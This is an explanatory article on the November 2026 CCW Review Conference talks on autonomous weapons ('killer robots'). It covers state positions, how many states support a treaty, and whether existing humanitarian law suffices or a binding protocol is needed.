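The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

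Russia and the United States had set out different positions in September. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States, which had rejected the term "human control" six months earlier, called the group's work on control and human judgement a critical advance. It asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, because states had not agreed on how existing law applies or on when to review a modified weapon.

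Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations in November objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "elaborate", which some reports give as "develop". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

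The word "elaborate" has appeared in these talks before. In 2021, the previous Review Conference told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) called that mandate vague. In 2023 the parties asked the group for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument. That is progress, but at each step the parties have put off deciding whether to bind themselves.

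### How many states want a treaty

Reports of the number of states in favour range from about 70 to 163, mainly because they count different things. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the September session, the count was 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 parties make up about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties.

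Khaama Press reports that "around 100" countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, a looser test than being ready to negotiate on one particular text. The ICRC's figure of 163 refers to a resolution calling for negotiations, which the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee) approved in October. Countries outside the CCW can vote there, and a resolution needs only a majority.

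The most precise figure for support within the CCW is 70 parties. None of these levels of support is enough to adopt a treaty there, because a single party can block consensus.

### Arguments over new law

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. The United States, as summarised by the Lieber Institute, argues that IHL already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain accountable. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. India and Türkiye want to protect legitimate research and development, and India also warns against stigmatising the technology.

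Governments disagree about what existing law requires, which weakens the claim that it is enough. In a single afternoon in September, Israel's delegate denied that IHL requires a human determination in each use of an AWS, Norway's delegate said that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack after activation, and the ICRC's delegate said that humans must control the effects of each specific attack. Two armies could both promise to obey the same law and then use the same munition in quite different ways. Austria fears that such a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

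This is a good argument for writing down what the law requires, but a written text need not be binding. The United States wants more work on how IHL applies without committing itself to a treaty. A binding protocol would be harder for a government to set aside than its own directive. It could also add limits that IHL doesn't contain, such as a ban on weapons that target people. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of such weapons unless states prohibit them. Criminals won't obey a treaty, but they would find it harder to buy weapons that states had stopped making.

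The United States also argues that fixed standards would handicap armed forces against adversaries who face no such limits. This is a better argument against restraint by one country than against a treaty, which is supposed to bind the adversary too. But the adversary's compliance would be hard to check, because a munition limited to one hour may look exactly like one limited to nine, and an army could change the setting after the inspectors had left.

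Supporters of a binding instrument also face a risk. The September text allows people to exercise control "indirectly", so if the parties adopted it unchanged as a protocol, pre-programming would count as a form of control under a treaty. Governments that now say the law requires more would then find that harder to argue. Campaigners for a binding instrument therefore have reason to care at least as much about the word "indirectly" as about the instrument's legal status.

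States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. Without the consensus rule, supporters could write stricter terms, including a duty to keep a working link. But the United States and Russia never joined either treaty, and South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A strict treaty might therefore leave out the armies most likely to use these weapons. If those armies could accept a CCW protocol, though, it might allow nearly everything they already plan to do.
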